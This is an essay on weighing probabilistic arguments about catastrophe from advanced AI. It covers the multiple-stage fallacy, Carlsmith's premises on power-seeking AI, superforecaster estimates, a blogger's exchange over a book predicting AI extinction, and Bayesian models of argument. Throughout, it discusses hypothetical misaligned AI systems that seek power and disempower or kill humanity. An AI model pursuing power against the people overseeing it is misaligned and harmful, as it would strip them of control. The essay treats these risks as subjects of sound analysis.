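In one of their experiments, students estimated the probability that a person had died of various causes. They gave natural causes 58% on average. But when students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. In 1995, Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found a similar effect in doctors. They described a patient with abdominal pain and offered two diagnoses and "none of the above", which the doctors gave a probability of 50%. For other doctors, they split "none of the above" into three more diagnoses and a remainder, and these together got 69%.

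A list can also make people overlook what it leaves out. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with a branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major branches, almost 40 percentage points of probability should have moved to "all other problems", but the probability people gave that branch rose only from about 8% to 14%.

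Steven Sloman and colleagues complicated the theory in 2004 when they found that the effect of listing examples depends on which examples are listed. People thought a death less likely to be from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than from "disease". The unusual examples seem to have drawn their attention away from heart disease and cancer. So a writer who illustrates AI risk with a few exotic scenarios may make it seem less likely. Judging alternatives separately and adding up the estimates inflates the total more dependably. This exaggerates the danger when someone considers ten kinds of disaster, or the chance of survival when they consider ten things that might save us.

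### Different answers to Carlsmith's questions

Other people's estimates for Carlsmith's argument show how far the choice of stages can explain a disagreement. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI agrees that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is at least 5% but thinks 5% is much too low. He uses three steps instead of Carlsmith's six. He assigns a probability of 0.85 to the necessary AI systems becoming possible in time, 0.95 to alignment then being hard, and 0.95 to catastrophe given both, which multiply to about 77%.

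After the first premise about timing, Carlsmith has five more. For someone who shares Soares's view, those five should multiply to about 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95), so each has to average about 0.98. A reviewer who believes this might still write down 0.9 each time, because a row of 98s looks arrogant. Her total would then fall from 77% to 50%. That is a large error from a small change to each premise, but 50% is still far above Carlsmith's 5%. He gave 0.4 to alignment being hard, which is too low to be a cautious version of 0.95. He and Soares disagree about AI itself. For example, Soares does not expect people to respond adequately to warning shots, and he thinks they would fail at alignment even if it were fairly easy.

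Soares also thinks that the argument for survival should be the one with many steps. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he says Carlsmith asks how people might fail to avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked how they might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland suspects that this framing leads Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers to underestimate the risk. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly says that 95% confidence in avoiding such a disaster seems very high, because we should expect catastrophe if nothing surprising happens.

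We can test Lifland's suspicion by making both estimates. Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 0.6 to people finding a way to align powerful AI, 0.7 to every leading developer then using it, and 0.7 to this lasting. She then estimates a 29% chance of reaching safety. She can also accept Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe without contradicting herself, because in the other 66% of futures the world in 2070 is neither safe nor ruined. But she should be able to describe those futures, and if she can't see how the world could stay in that condition for long, one of her two estimates is wrong, and Lifland's framing has helped her notice it.

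Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, disagreed with Carlsmith in the opposite direction. The company Good Judgment asked a group of them to estimate probabilities for his six premises, and Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and last updated their forecasts in May 2023. The middle column below gives their median final forecasts.

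| Premise | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

The forecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three. Combining their first three figures with his last three gives about 10%, twice his own estimate. So their low total depends entirely on what they expected to happen after someone builds dangerous systems, and above all on premise 5, to which they gave 5% and he gave 40%. They may not have fully imagined a world in which AI systems had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage while pursuing power, or they may have expected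 damage on that scale to provoke an overwhelming response. A reluctance to give extreme figures can't be the explanation, because 5% is extreme. Carlsmith is less inclined to defer to forecasters on premise 6, because he considers it largely a matter of ethics.

The superforecasters' stated probability for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product in the table. This looks like a mistake, but medians do not have to multiply. Here are three imaginary forecasters and an argument with two steps:

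| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

Each forecaster has multiplied correctly, yet the product of the group's median probabilities for the two steps is 0.04, while the median of the forecasters' own products is 0.18. Most of the group doubt step 1 and most doubt step 2, but only Ben doubts both, so multiplying the medians treats the group as if everyone doubted both steps.

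A forecaster's overall figure may also differ from the product of her own stage estimates if she judges the whole question directly. In its survey, Good Judgment described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked forecasters whether multiplying their six figures gave a significantly different answer from a direct estimate, and in which direction. We can't tell from the medians alone how much of the gap comes from such differences and how much from the arithmetic of medians.

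The superforecasters also answered some questions that were not divided into premises. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, by 2070. If AGI arrived by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is higher than the 1% from the six premises, as we would expect if the premises had lowered their estimates, but it also covers an extra 130 years. Results like these have made Carlsmith somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate, but he hasn't changed it much because the forecasters' written arguments did not persuade him.

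### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

A recent exchange tests Yudkowsky's charge on a complete example. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* that several things could prevent this. If we write his figures as the chances that each safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, they are:

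| What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training doesn't align them | 0.3 |
| Better alignment methods don't work either | 0.3 |
| No near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 0.4 |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 0.8 |
| All five | 0.026 |

He considers 2.6% a horrifying risk, greater than a person's chance of dying in a car crash, but far below the book's near-certainty. He expects to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy, and replies that his figures are explicitly conditional and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when they should.

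Harms replies that saying the figures are conditional doesn't make them so, and accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors. Harms's best evidence concerns the two steps about alignment. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for expecting better methods to work include directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many different environments. But that step assumes that ordinary training, which already includes a good deal of both, has failed, so he counts the same reasons for hope twice.

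For example, suppose alignment is easy in 75% of possible worlds. In those worlds, ordinary training works 90% of the time, and better methods work in 90% of the cases where it fails. In the other 25%, alignment is hard, and the corresponding figures are 10% and 20%. Ordinary training then works in 70% of all worlds, as he says. But if it fails, we are probably in a world where alignment is hard, and better methods have only a 37.5% chance of working, not the 70% he gave. That change alone would raise his total from 2.6% to 5.4%.

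Some of his other reasons still apply if ordinary training fails. He mentions tools for inspecting how an AI system works internally, lie detectors, and help from AI systems that are not yet dangerous. So his figure might be defensible, but he needs to defend it using only these reasons. Harms suggests merging the two steps into one, with a 91% chance that alignment works somehow. Merging them doesn't change the arithmetic, but it is a useful test because someone who finds 70% reasonable for each step may hesitate to give 91% overall.

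Harms also made a mistake. He took the step about ordinary training to be about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his essay, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, pointed out that the blogger was probably using "RLHF" as shorthand for present alignment methods in general. Harms agreed that he should have checked, and added a note that much of his criticism of RLHF might fail. But the broader reading strengthens his complaint about double counting, because it leaves fewer methods that could still succeed after ordinary training fails.

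Harms's objection to the step about near misses is weaker. Bentham's Bulldog gives people a 60% chance of shutting the AI down in time. Harms says that this requires five things: the AI does something frightening, people notice, they unite against it, they win, and they then ban the technology more or less permanently. He gives each an 80% chance and multiplies them to get about one in three, which is the same procedure he objects to. A response strong enough to defeat a dangerous AI system would probably also be strong enough to ban it, so the later figures should be well above 80%. Harms does show that 60% is a stronger claim than it looks, since it requires an average of 90% for his five conditions. He also notices that Bentham's Bulldog may be counting a ban twice, because a possible global ban is also one of his reasons why people might never build superintelligence.

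The evidence that the stages miss routes to catastrophe is mixed. Harms mentions that people could deliberately use AI to do terrible things, but Bentham's Bulldog estimates that risk separately, at about 8%, and his 2.6% covers only misaligned AI. Another of Harms's examples does reveal a gap. The two agreed to read "aligned by default" as meaning that the large majority of AI systems end up aligned, but a single rogue system with a sufficiently terrible weapon might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The stages also leave out some ways to survive, and Bentham's Bulldog considered adding an allowance for those but decided against it.

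The charge of avoiding extreme probabilities doesn't fit his figures well. He gives a 30% chance that ordinary training fails, and a person drawn towards the middle would have gone higher. The charge does fit a reader he imagines, who finds these questions too hard and gives 50% to every step. He notes that she would get 3.1%, close to his own answer. Harms proposes only two stages: whether people build superintelligence and, if they do, whether it turns out fine. The same reader would then get 25%. Giving 50% to every step is not a neutral way to express ignorance, because the result depends on the number of steps even when nothing about AI has changed.

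Bentham's Bulldog remarks that five steps at 90% each would give only 59%. A commenter on the review asks why he multiplies them as if they were independent, when mistakes in the five predictions are likely to be correlated. The chain rule doesn't require independence, because it uses the probability of each step given the earlier ones, so the objection succeeds only against someone who estimated each step by itself.

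Finally, Harms points out that the book's title is a conditional, so the book is not refuted if governments ban superintelligence and everyone lives. On the blogger's figures, the chance of catastrophe if people build superintelligence is 2.9%, and if they also fail to shut it down it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. The correction is fair, and 7.2% is above the 5% below which Harms would call someone overconfident or uninformed, but it is still far below what the book claims. Even if we accept both the 37.5% for better alignment methods and Harms's one in three for a shutdown, the original product rises only to about 9%. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain why Bentham's Bulldog ended up at 2.6% rather than 9%. To get from 9% to near-certainty, a reader needs arguments about AI that show alignment will very probably fail.

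### What an undivided estimate hides

Yudkowsky says that he has never reasoned by multiplying stages and advises others not to. But a person who refuses to divide a claim is still committed to probabilities for its parts. A MIRI document quoted in the comments on Harms's essay summarises the case for extinction under four headings: AI can go beyond human ability, superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals, those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and building such an AI would be lethally dangerous. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of a catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment. If his confidence rests on these four claims, he must give each one an average probability of about 99.7%, assuming the earlier ones are true. He may have good grounds for such high probabilities, or he may know of other routes to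 catastrophe. In either case, his critics can use the division to decide what to ask him.

Critics have trouble replying to an argument that isn't divided into stages. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the book relies on parables and does not lay out its premises clearly, which makes it hard even to identify what to answer. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, had to divide up the book's case himself to review it.

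Dividing an estimate also makes it easier to correct. Bentham's Bulldog originally gave a 70% chance that a superintelligent AI would be able to kill or disempower everyone, assuming that advanced AI could only run in data centres. When he learned that it might soon run on a personal computer, he raised the figure to 80%, which raised his overall estimate from 2.3% to 2.6%. If he had started with a single overall impression, he would have had no obvious way to tell how much this discovery should change it.

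People's overall impressions can also be biased. In a 1973 experiment, Maya Bar-Hillel let people bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although their chance of success was only 48%. They seem to have started from 90% and adjusted down too little. A reader who judges a whole argument by how convincing each step feels can make the same mistake. Refusing to multiply the probabilities of the stages can therefore make a conclusion look too probable, even though dividing an argument into stages can also make it look too improbable.

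A reader can estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, estimate it again by multiplying her probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, and compare the results. Suppose her direct estimate is 20% but the premises multiply to 2%. She should check whether she assumed the earlier premises were true when she judged each later one, whether any premise she gave 90% should have had 99%, and whether catastrophe could happen in a way the premises leave out. If she finds such a way, she can add it and say how likely she thinks it is. If she still stands by all her figures and can't name another way, she has no good reason to keep the 20%.

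## Weighing an argument against the prior probability of its conclusion

To multiply the probabilities of an argument's steps, a reader has to estimate each one, and she may not know the subject well enough to trust her estimates. But she may know that someone has argued for a surprising conclusion and that nobody has refuted the argument. She can treat this as evidence, much as a doctor treats a positive test.

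Suppose her prior odds on the conclusion are 1 to 999, a credence of 0.001. She judges that an unrefuted argument this good is 20 times as likely to exist if the conclusion is true as if it is false. Bayes' theorem then gives

new odds = 1/999 × 20 = 20/999

which is a credence of about 2%. She now finds the conclusion about twenty times as probable as before, and still thinks it almost certainly false. If we hear only the second half of this, we might wrongly suppose that she ignored the argument.

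People with other priors end up elsewhere, even if they agree with her about the argument:

| Prior credence | Credence after a likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |

Zenker (2012), in *Bayesian Argumentation*, distinguishes the force of an argument, for which the likelihood ratio is one measure, from the hearer's final credence in its conclusion. Two people can agree on the force and still disagree about the conclusion because they started from different priors. Someone whose prior is exactly 0 will stay at 0 whatever the likelihood ratio, so a Bayesian who wants to be open to argument has to avoid a prior of 0.

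### Where the likelihood ratio comes from

The ratio would be 20 if, for example, 60% of true surprising claims and 3% of false ones had a persuasive argument that nobody has refuted. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 surprising claims are true. Then 6 true claims and about 300 false ones have such an argument, so a claim with an unrefuted argument has a 6 in 306 chance of being true, which is the same 2%.

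The 3% matters more than the 60%. Raising the 60% to its maximum of 100% would only increase the ratio from 20 to 33, but there is no limit to how far the ratio can rise as the 3% shrinks. The 3% depends on how easily clever people can build a persuasive case for something false, and on how often critics then miss the flaw. Suppose people can build such a case for nine false claims in ten:

| Share of flawed arguments that critics refute | False claims with an unrefuted argument | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 0.1% |
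|---|---|---|---|
| 29 in 30 | 3% | 20 | 2% |
| 9 in 10 | 9% | 6.7 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 45% | 1.3 | 0.13% |

In the last row, the critics' failure to refute an argument is almost worthless as evidence. The same is true in any field full of unrefuted arguments for false conclusions, because those arguments show how often its critics miss a flaw. An ancient Greek who had heard Zeno on motion and Eubulides on heaps knew several arguments that nobody could fault but whose conclusions were plainly false. He had good reason to dismiss the next such argument about infinity or vagueness. He had less reason to dismiss a geometrical proof, because geometers had a good record of catching one another's mistakes.

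It also matters who has looked for a flaw. If a reader would notice the mistake in only half of all flawed arguments, her finding none at most doubles the odds that the argument is free of mistakes. If a hundred specialists have looked and found none, that is stronger evidence, unless they would all miss the same mistake. If nobody has looked, the lack of a refutation is very weak evidence for the argument.

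A sceptic and a proponent of the AI argument may therefore agree on every step of the argument but disagree about the ratio. The sceptic might compare the argument with earlier predictions of the end of the world, and the proponent with earlier warnings about dangerous technologies. These two groups may have very different track records, and it isn't obvious which one the argument belongs to.

### When nobody can find a rival theory

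Scientists sometimes treat a failed search as evidence too. No existing experiment can test string theory directly, yet some physicists trust it, partly because years of effort have not produced a satisfactory alternative. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask whether failing to find an alternative can be a good reason to trust a theory.

A theory about particles doesn't predict that physicists will fail to find another theory, so the failure can't support it in the usual way. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger connect the failure to the theory's chances of being right through the number of rival theories that fit the existing data, whether or not anyone has thought of them. If there are few rivals, a search for one is more likely to fail, and the theory physicists already have is more likely to be right because there were fewer wrong ones they could have found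 instead. A failed search suggests that there are few rivals, and so indirectly supports the theory.

They prove that a failed search raises the probability of the theory under five assumptions, most of which are mild. For example, they assume that more rivals never make a failed search more likely, and that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals. (*A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general version without the independence assumption.) The result holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many rivals, as long as she isn't certain.

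But the proof doesn't say how much support the theory gets, and it may be very little. A search can also fail because the problem is too hard for the people working on it. Here are some invented chances that a search finds nothing:

| | Few rivals exist | Many rivals exist |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hard problem | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose a theory is equally likely to have few or many rivals, and the problem it addresses is equally likely to be easy or hard. The theory has an 80% chance of being right if it has few rivals and 20% if it has many. After a failed search for rivals, the probability that the theory is right rises from 50% to 59%, and the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 65%. The theory's probability would rise to 73% if we knew in advance that the problem was easy, but only to 52% if we knew it was hard.

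We can apply the same reasoning to arguments, with flaws in place of rival theories. When critics fail to find a flaw, it becomes more likely that the argument has none, and also more likely that flaws of this kind are hard to find, as they were for Zeno's critics.

Dawid and colleagues suggest choosing between these explanations by checking how often similar theories from the same research programme have passed their tests. If they have often passed, they probably had few rivals, and the new theory probably has few too. In a later paper, *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid argues that the priors needed for substantial support are plausible in a successful field. Particle physicists were confident that they would find some form of the Higgs mechanism because nothing else seemed able to account for their data, and they later appeared to find it.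 Philosophical theories have no such record of tests, so Dawid and colleagues doubt that anyone can say how much a failed search for alternatives supports one. A similar problem applies, at least for now, to forecasts about machines that nobody has built.

Not everyone accepts that a failed search is evidence. Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof can't persuade an empiricist who thinks that only observations within a theory's subject matter can support that theory. This objection is serious in physics, but it has less weight against using the survival of an argument as evidence, because we can check in other cases how often surviving arguments had true conclusions.

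### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from an argument

The evidence so far has been that people looked for a mistake and didn't find one. We also learn from following an argument ourselves, but standard Bayesian theory has trouble explaining how. A bet against a logical truth is certain to lose, so a person with consistent credences must give every logical truth a credence of 1. She must therefore already know every logical consequence of her beliefs, so no proof could teach her anything.

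This theory rules out the person described earlier, who discovers that two premises she finds probable entail a conclusion she doubts. Yet real people make such discoveries all the time. Garber remarks in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that not knowing the first prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

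Garber took up the problem because of a puzzle raised by the philosopher Clark Glymour. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way they couldn't explain. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained the shift. But if he was already certain of the shift, learning about it could not raise his credence in anything. Garber answers that Einstein learned instead that his theory implied the shift.

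Garber suggests making room for this kind of discovery by treating Bayesian theory as a pocket calculator for particular problems rather than a design for a perfect scientific robot. We enter only the sentences that concern us, which can include "A entails B" as a single unit whose logic we don't analyse. A person can then give that sentence a credence of, say, 0.4, and update on it like any other evidence. To preserve the meaning of "entails", Garber adds the rule that anyone certain of both A and "A entails B" must be certain of B. More exactly, she must give zero probability to A being true, A entailing B, and B being false all together.

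He gives a numerical example, in which a scientist is certain of some old evidence but not sure whether her theory entails it:

| | Theory entails the evidence | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Theory is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Theory is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her credence in the theory is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When she works out that the theory entails the evidence, only the first column is left, and her credence rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. She was already certain of the evidence, so the whole increase comes from learning the entailment. Other figures would have given a smaller increase or none. Garber proves only that credences like these are possible, and says that someone would have to examine the historical cases to find out whether scientists had them.

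An unwelcome conclusion has the opposite effect. Let A be the premises of an argument and B its conclusion. By Garber's rule, whenever A is true and A entails B, B is true as well, so the first two together can't be more probable than B. Dividing by the probability that A entails B gives

P(A given that A entails B) ≤ P(B) / P(A entails B)

Suppose a reader's credence in the conclusion is 0.01, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the premises entail it. If she then finds that they do, her credence in the premises can be at most 0.02, however plausible they seemed before. This is a Moorean reversal for people who are not certain that the conclusion is false. The credence she can keep in the premises approaches zero as her prior credence in the conclusion does.

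Philosophers still disagree about whether Garber solved Glymour's puzzle. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach like Garber's can solve it, and *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* calls two later versions either unsound or under-motivated. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops an idea of Ian Hacking's into a different Bayesian theory that allows people to be ignorant of logic. Most of this dispute doesn't affect the bound on the premises, which requires only ordinary probability, Garber's rule, and the assumption that people may be unsure whether one claim entails another.

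### Changing your mind as little as possible

Most people who argue for a conclusion give reasons to believe the premises as well as pointing out a logical connection. Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, build a theory of arguments on this observation, with the slogan "argumentation is learning". The hearer starts with a set of credences, and what she learns about the premises constrains her new ones. For instance, if she learns "if A, then C" from a source she fully trusts, her new credence in C given A must be 1. She then adopts the credences that satisfy the constraints and otherwise differ as little as possible from her old ones.

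Eva and Hartmann measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. We list all the possible cases, and add up over them

new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

The sum is zero if nothing changes and grows as the new credences move away from the old. When someone becomes certain of an ordinary fact, minimizing the divergence gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem. Other measures have this property too, and Eva and Hartmann leave open which one fits human reasoning best.

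They don't treat "if A, then C" as an ordinary fact, because doing so can give absurd results. Suppose there is gold in exactly one quarter of a country, and you think each quarter equally likely. If the gold is in the west, you think it 50% likely to be in the south-west. A geologist then tells you that this figure is 50%, which you already thought. But if we read "if it is in the west, it is in the south-west" as the claim that the gold isn't in the north-west, your credence in that claim was 75%. Lowering it to 50% would double your credence that the gold is in the north-west, from 25% to 50%, even though you learned nothing new.

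Here is an example of the method at work. A detective is investigating the theft of a necklace. She is 60% confident that the hall clock was right that night (A) and 10% confident that the cook is the thief (C), and sees no connection between the two. Then she works out the household's movements and realises that if the clock was right, only the cook could have taken the necklace. She must now give no credence to the clock being right and the cook being innocent, a combination that used to have a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The table shows three ways of doing this:

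| | Clock was right | Cook is the thief | Divergence from old credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 10% | |
| Keeps her confidence in the clock | 60% | 64% | 1.38 |
| Keeps her confidence in the cook | 6% | 10% | 0.82 |
| Keeps neither fixed | 13% | 22% | 0.78 |

If she has learned nothing else, the last row changes her credences least. Her credence in the cook's guilt doubles, and her credence in the clock falls by more than three quarters. Trusting the cook and blaming the clock would be nearly as small a change, but accepting the argument at face value, as in the first of the three options, would be a much larger one.

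### Reading an argument forwards or backwards

The detective will probably look for more evidence. If a clockmaker tells her that the clock keeps good time, she can reason forwards from "if the clock was right, the cook did it" and "the clock was right" to "the cook did it". This is called modus ponens. If the cook produces an alibi, she can reason backwards from the same conditional and "the cook didn't do it" to "the clock was wrong". This is called modus tollens, and it is the form a Moorean reversal uses.

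Eva, Hartmann and Singmann, in *A New Probabilistic Explanation of the Modus Ponens–Modus Tollens Asymmetry*, compare the two when the new evidence is equally good. Let λ be the share of the detective's remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If λ is 0.75, the clockmaker raises her credence in the clock from 60% to 90%, and the alibi lowers her credence in the cook's guilt from 10% to 2.5%. After each argument, her credence in what it concludes is:

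forwards: P(C) = λ + (1 − λ) × P(A or C)

backwards: P(not A) = λ + (1 − λ) × P(not both A and C)

The probabilities on the right are her old ones. With the detective's figures, the forward argument makes her 91% confident that the cook is guilty, and the backward argument makes her 98.5% confident that the clock was wrong. In general, the forward argument gives the higher credence when A and C were more likely to be both true than both false. Otherwise, the backward argument does.

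A little algebra turns this condition into a familiar one. The probability of A plus the probability of C equals 1, plus the probability that both are true, minus the probability that both are false. So the forward reading does better exactly when

P(A) > P(not C)

This is Moore's comparison, made with the credences we had before we saw the conflict. The detective was 60% confident that the clock was right and 90% confident that the cook was innocent, so it is more reasonable to conclude that the clock was wrong than that the cook was guilty.

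People seem to find the backward form less natural. In a 2001 meta-analysis by Walter Schroyens and colleagues, people accepted modus ponens 97% of the time and modus tollens 74% of the time, though both are valid. Eva and colleagues think this may be partly because people are often given premises for which the forward reading is stronger. They predict the preference will reverse for premises where it isn't.

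A backward argument can also fail because we should doubt its "if" statement. Suppose you believe that if you turn the key, the car starts, and this morning the car didn't start. Almost anyone would conclude that something is wrong with the car, rather than that they didn't turn the key. In the analysis by Eva and colleagues, this is the smaller change to your beliefs if, roughly, a broken car was more probable beforehand than an unturned key. If you are 99% sure you turned the key, and cars like yours break down 5% of the time, you should conclude that the car is broken. Similarly, a reader who is nearly certain that people will build advanced AI and that it won't cause a catastrophe should doubt the steps that lead from advanced AI to catastrophe.

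### What validity guarantees

Eva and Hartmann prove that when a hearer becomes certain of "if A, then C" and more confident of A, as in modus ponens, her credence in C always rises. They prove a similar result for modus tollens, and show that the common fallacies don't guarantee such a rise. For example, it is a fallacy to infer A from "if A, then C" and evidence for C, and on some priors the credence in A will fall. So validity is useful even to people who are unsure of their premises, because evidence for the premises can't count against the conclusion.

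The guarantee fails if the "if" statement becomes more probable without becoming certain. Ann thinks there is a 10% chance of rain. She gives an outdoor concert a 90% chance of going ahead if it stays dry and a 20% chance if it rains, so her overall credence that it will go ahead is 83%. A friend argues that the concert will go ahead because it is raining and the organisers have put up a few tents. Ann accepts that it is raining, and raises her 20% to 30% because of the tents. The friend has given her good evidence for both premises, but her credence that the concert will go ahead has fallen from 83% to 30%. The steps of a probabilistic chain are never certain, so making each step more plausible does not necessarily make the conclusion more plausible.

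Eva and Hartmann measure the strength of an argument by how much it raises the hearer's credence in the conclusion. Tod, in *Defending Classical Logic against Bayesian Measures of Argument Strength* (2026), objects that this makes strength depend on the hearer, when strength seems to belong to the argument. She thinks a measure should explain which features of an argument make it persuasive, as logic explains why a valid argument preserves truth. Eva and Hartmann could answer part of this objection, because they distinguish the strength of an argument on a particular occasion from the reliability of its form, which doesn't depend on anyone's prior.

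Tod also gives a counterexample to a rival measure, which Hartmann and Borut Trpin proposed in 2023. On their view, the premises of a strong argument fit the conclusion better than the denials of those premises do. Tod's first argument has the premises "Pia is bored" and "Pia is not sad" and the conclusion "Pia has a feeling." The second has the denials of those premises, "Pia is not bored" and "Pia is sad," and the same conclusion. Both arguments are clearly strong, but the two sets of premises can't each fit the conclusion better than the other. Tod shows that, on this measure, either one argument is weak or neither counts as an argument.

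She concludes that arguments can be strong in more than one way. "Lia is smart, so Lia is smart" preserves truth perfectly but won't persuade anybody. She accepts Bayesian measures as measures of persuasiveness and leaves the preservation of truth to classical logic.

That division fits unwelcome arguments, because a logically flawless argument can still give a particular reader no reason to believe its conclusion.

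### Counting the same doubt twice

A reader with a low prior for a conclusion may use it more than once without noticing, for example by letting it affect her opinion of the argument. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, students judged whether conclusions followed from premises, and were told to consider only the logic. One valid argument had the unbelievable conclusion that some vitamin tablets aren't nutritional, which follows if nothing nutritional is cheap but some vitamin tablets are. One invalid argument had the believable conclusion that cigarettes aren't the only addictive things. Its premises were that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are, from which the conclusion doesn't follow. The students accepted valid arguments far more often when the conclusions were believable, and sometimes preferred an invalid argument with a believable conclusion to a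 valid one with an unbelievable conclusion.

Eva and Hartmann suggest that people in such experiments are really judging how probable the conclusion is. That may be sensible in daily life, but it causes errors when the judgment is then used in Bayes' theorem. Suppose the reader whose prior odds are 1 to 999 lowers the likelihood ratio from 20 to 2 because the conclusion is so far-fetched. She will then give the conclusion a probability of 0.2% when she should give it 2%. One probability in the ratio is conditional on the conclusion being true and the other on its being false, so her opinion of how likely the conclusion is should enter only through the prior odds. She may well end up nearly certain that the argument contains a mistake, but that should be a result of her calculation, not an input to it.

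A reader can make the same error when assigning probabilities to the steps of a chain. Suppose she accepts 0.8 for people building advanced AI and 0.5 for its being misaligned. She would have accepted 0.5 for the last step too, but she assigns it 0.05 because it leads to a catastrophe she finds incredible. Her prior has therefore already lowered the product from 20% to 2%. If she then discounts it further to 0.2% because the conclusion is so extreme, she has counted the same disbelief twice.

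She could avoid this by asking what probability she would give the last step if it led to an unremarkable conclusion. If the answer is still 0.05, she has separate reasons for doubting the step and should be able to give them. If the answer is 0.5, the low figure came from her prior, and she has to defend it as a view about catastrophe. She may still think that 2% is too high, but she needs a new reason for doubt, such as a gap between two of the steps.

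A reader makes a similar mistake if she combines her own prior with the probability a writer states. Carlsmith's 5% came from credences that already reflected his general opinions about technology, companies and governments, so it isn't a likelihood ratio. A reader who adopts all six of his figures adopts those opinions too, and must give his conclusion a probability of at least 5%. If she would rather start from her own prior, she has to estimate the likelihood ratio herself, which is how much more likely she was to meet an argument like his if the conclusion is true than if it is false.

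People can also count the evidence for a conclusion twice. Garber points out that if a scientist designed a theory to fit a known fact, the fit should not impress her afterwards, because she took the fact into account when she first judged how plausible the theory was. Similarly, if a reader already knew when she chose her prior of 0.001 that able people defend the conclusion with arguments nobody has refuted, she can't multiply her odds by 20 because of those arguments. Nor should she multiply by 20 for each new version of an argument. Two independent arguments, each with a ratio of 20, would raise her probability from 0.1% to about 29%, but if the second only restates the first, she should stay at the 2% she reached after the first.

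## Where the prior comes from and who must argue for it

Someone who calls a conclusion implausible, but can't find a mistake in the argument for it, is claiming that its prior is low. People use "implausible" both for claims they think are 10% likely and for claims they think have a one in a billion chance of being true, so we need to know what probability she has in mind and what she bases it on.

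### Comparing AI with past cases

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of past cases similar to the one in question. Sceptics about AI tend to choose earlier technologies that people feared. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, William MacAskill (2019) lists several that he thinks people have widely regarded as more dangerous than they are, including nuclear power, trains, bicycles and many modern drugs. He admits that these are only anecdotes, and would like somebody to investigate how often people overreact or underreact to new technologies. Asbestos and leaded petrol would be examples of underreaction.

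People who worry about AI may prefer to set the prior by counting species. *Homo sapiens* once shared the planet with Neanderthals and several other human species, all of which are now extinct, though researchers still dispute how much our ancestors were to blame.

A simple way to turn such a record into a prior is Laplace's rule of succession. If an outcome has happened k times in n cases, the rule gives it a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) in the next case. This keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1 when the record is short. With invented counts, the two reference classes give priors that differ a hundredfold:

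| Reference class | Cases | Disasters | Prior | After a likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies that people feared | 198 | 0 | 1/200 = 0.5% | 9% |
| Species that met a more capable rival | 8 | 4 | 5/10 = 50% | 95% |

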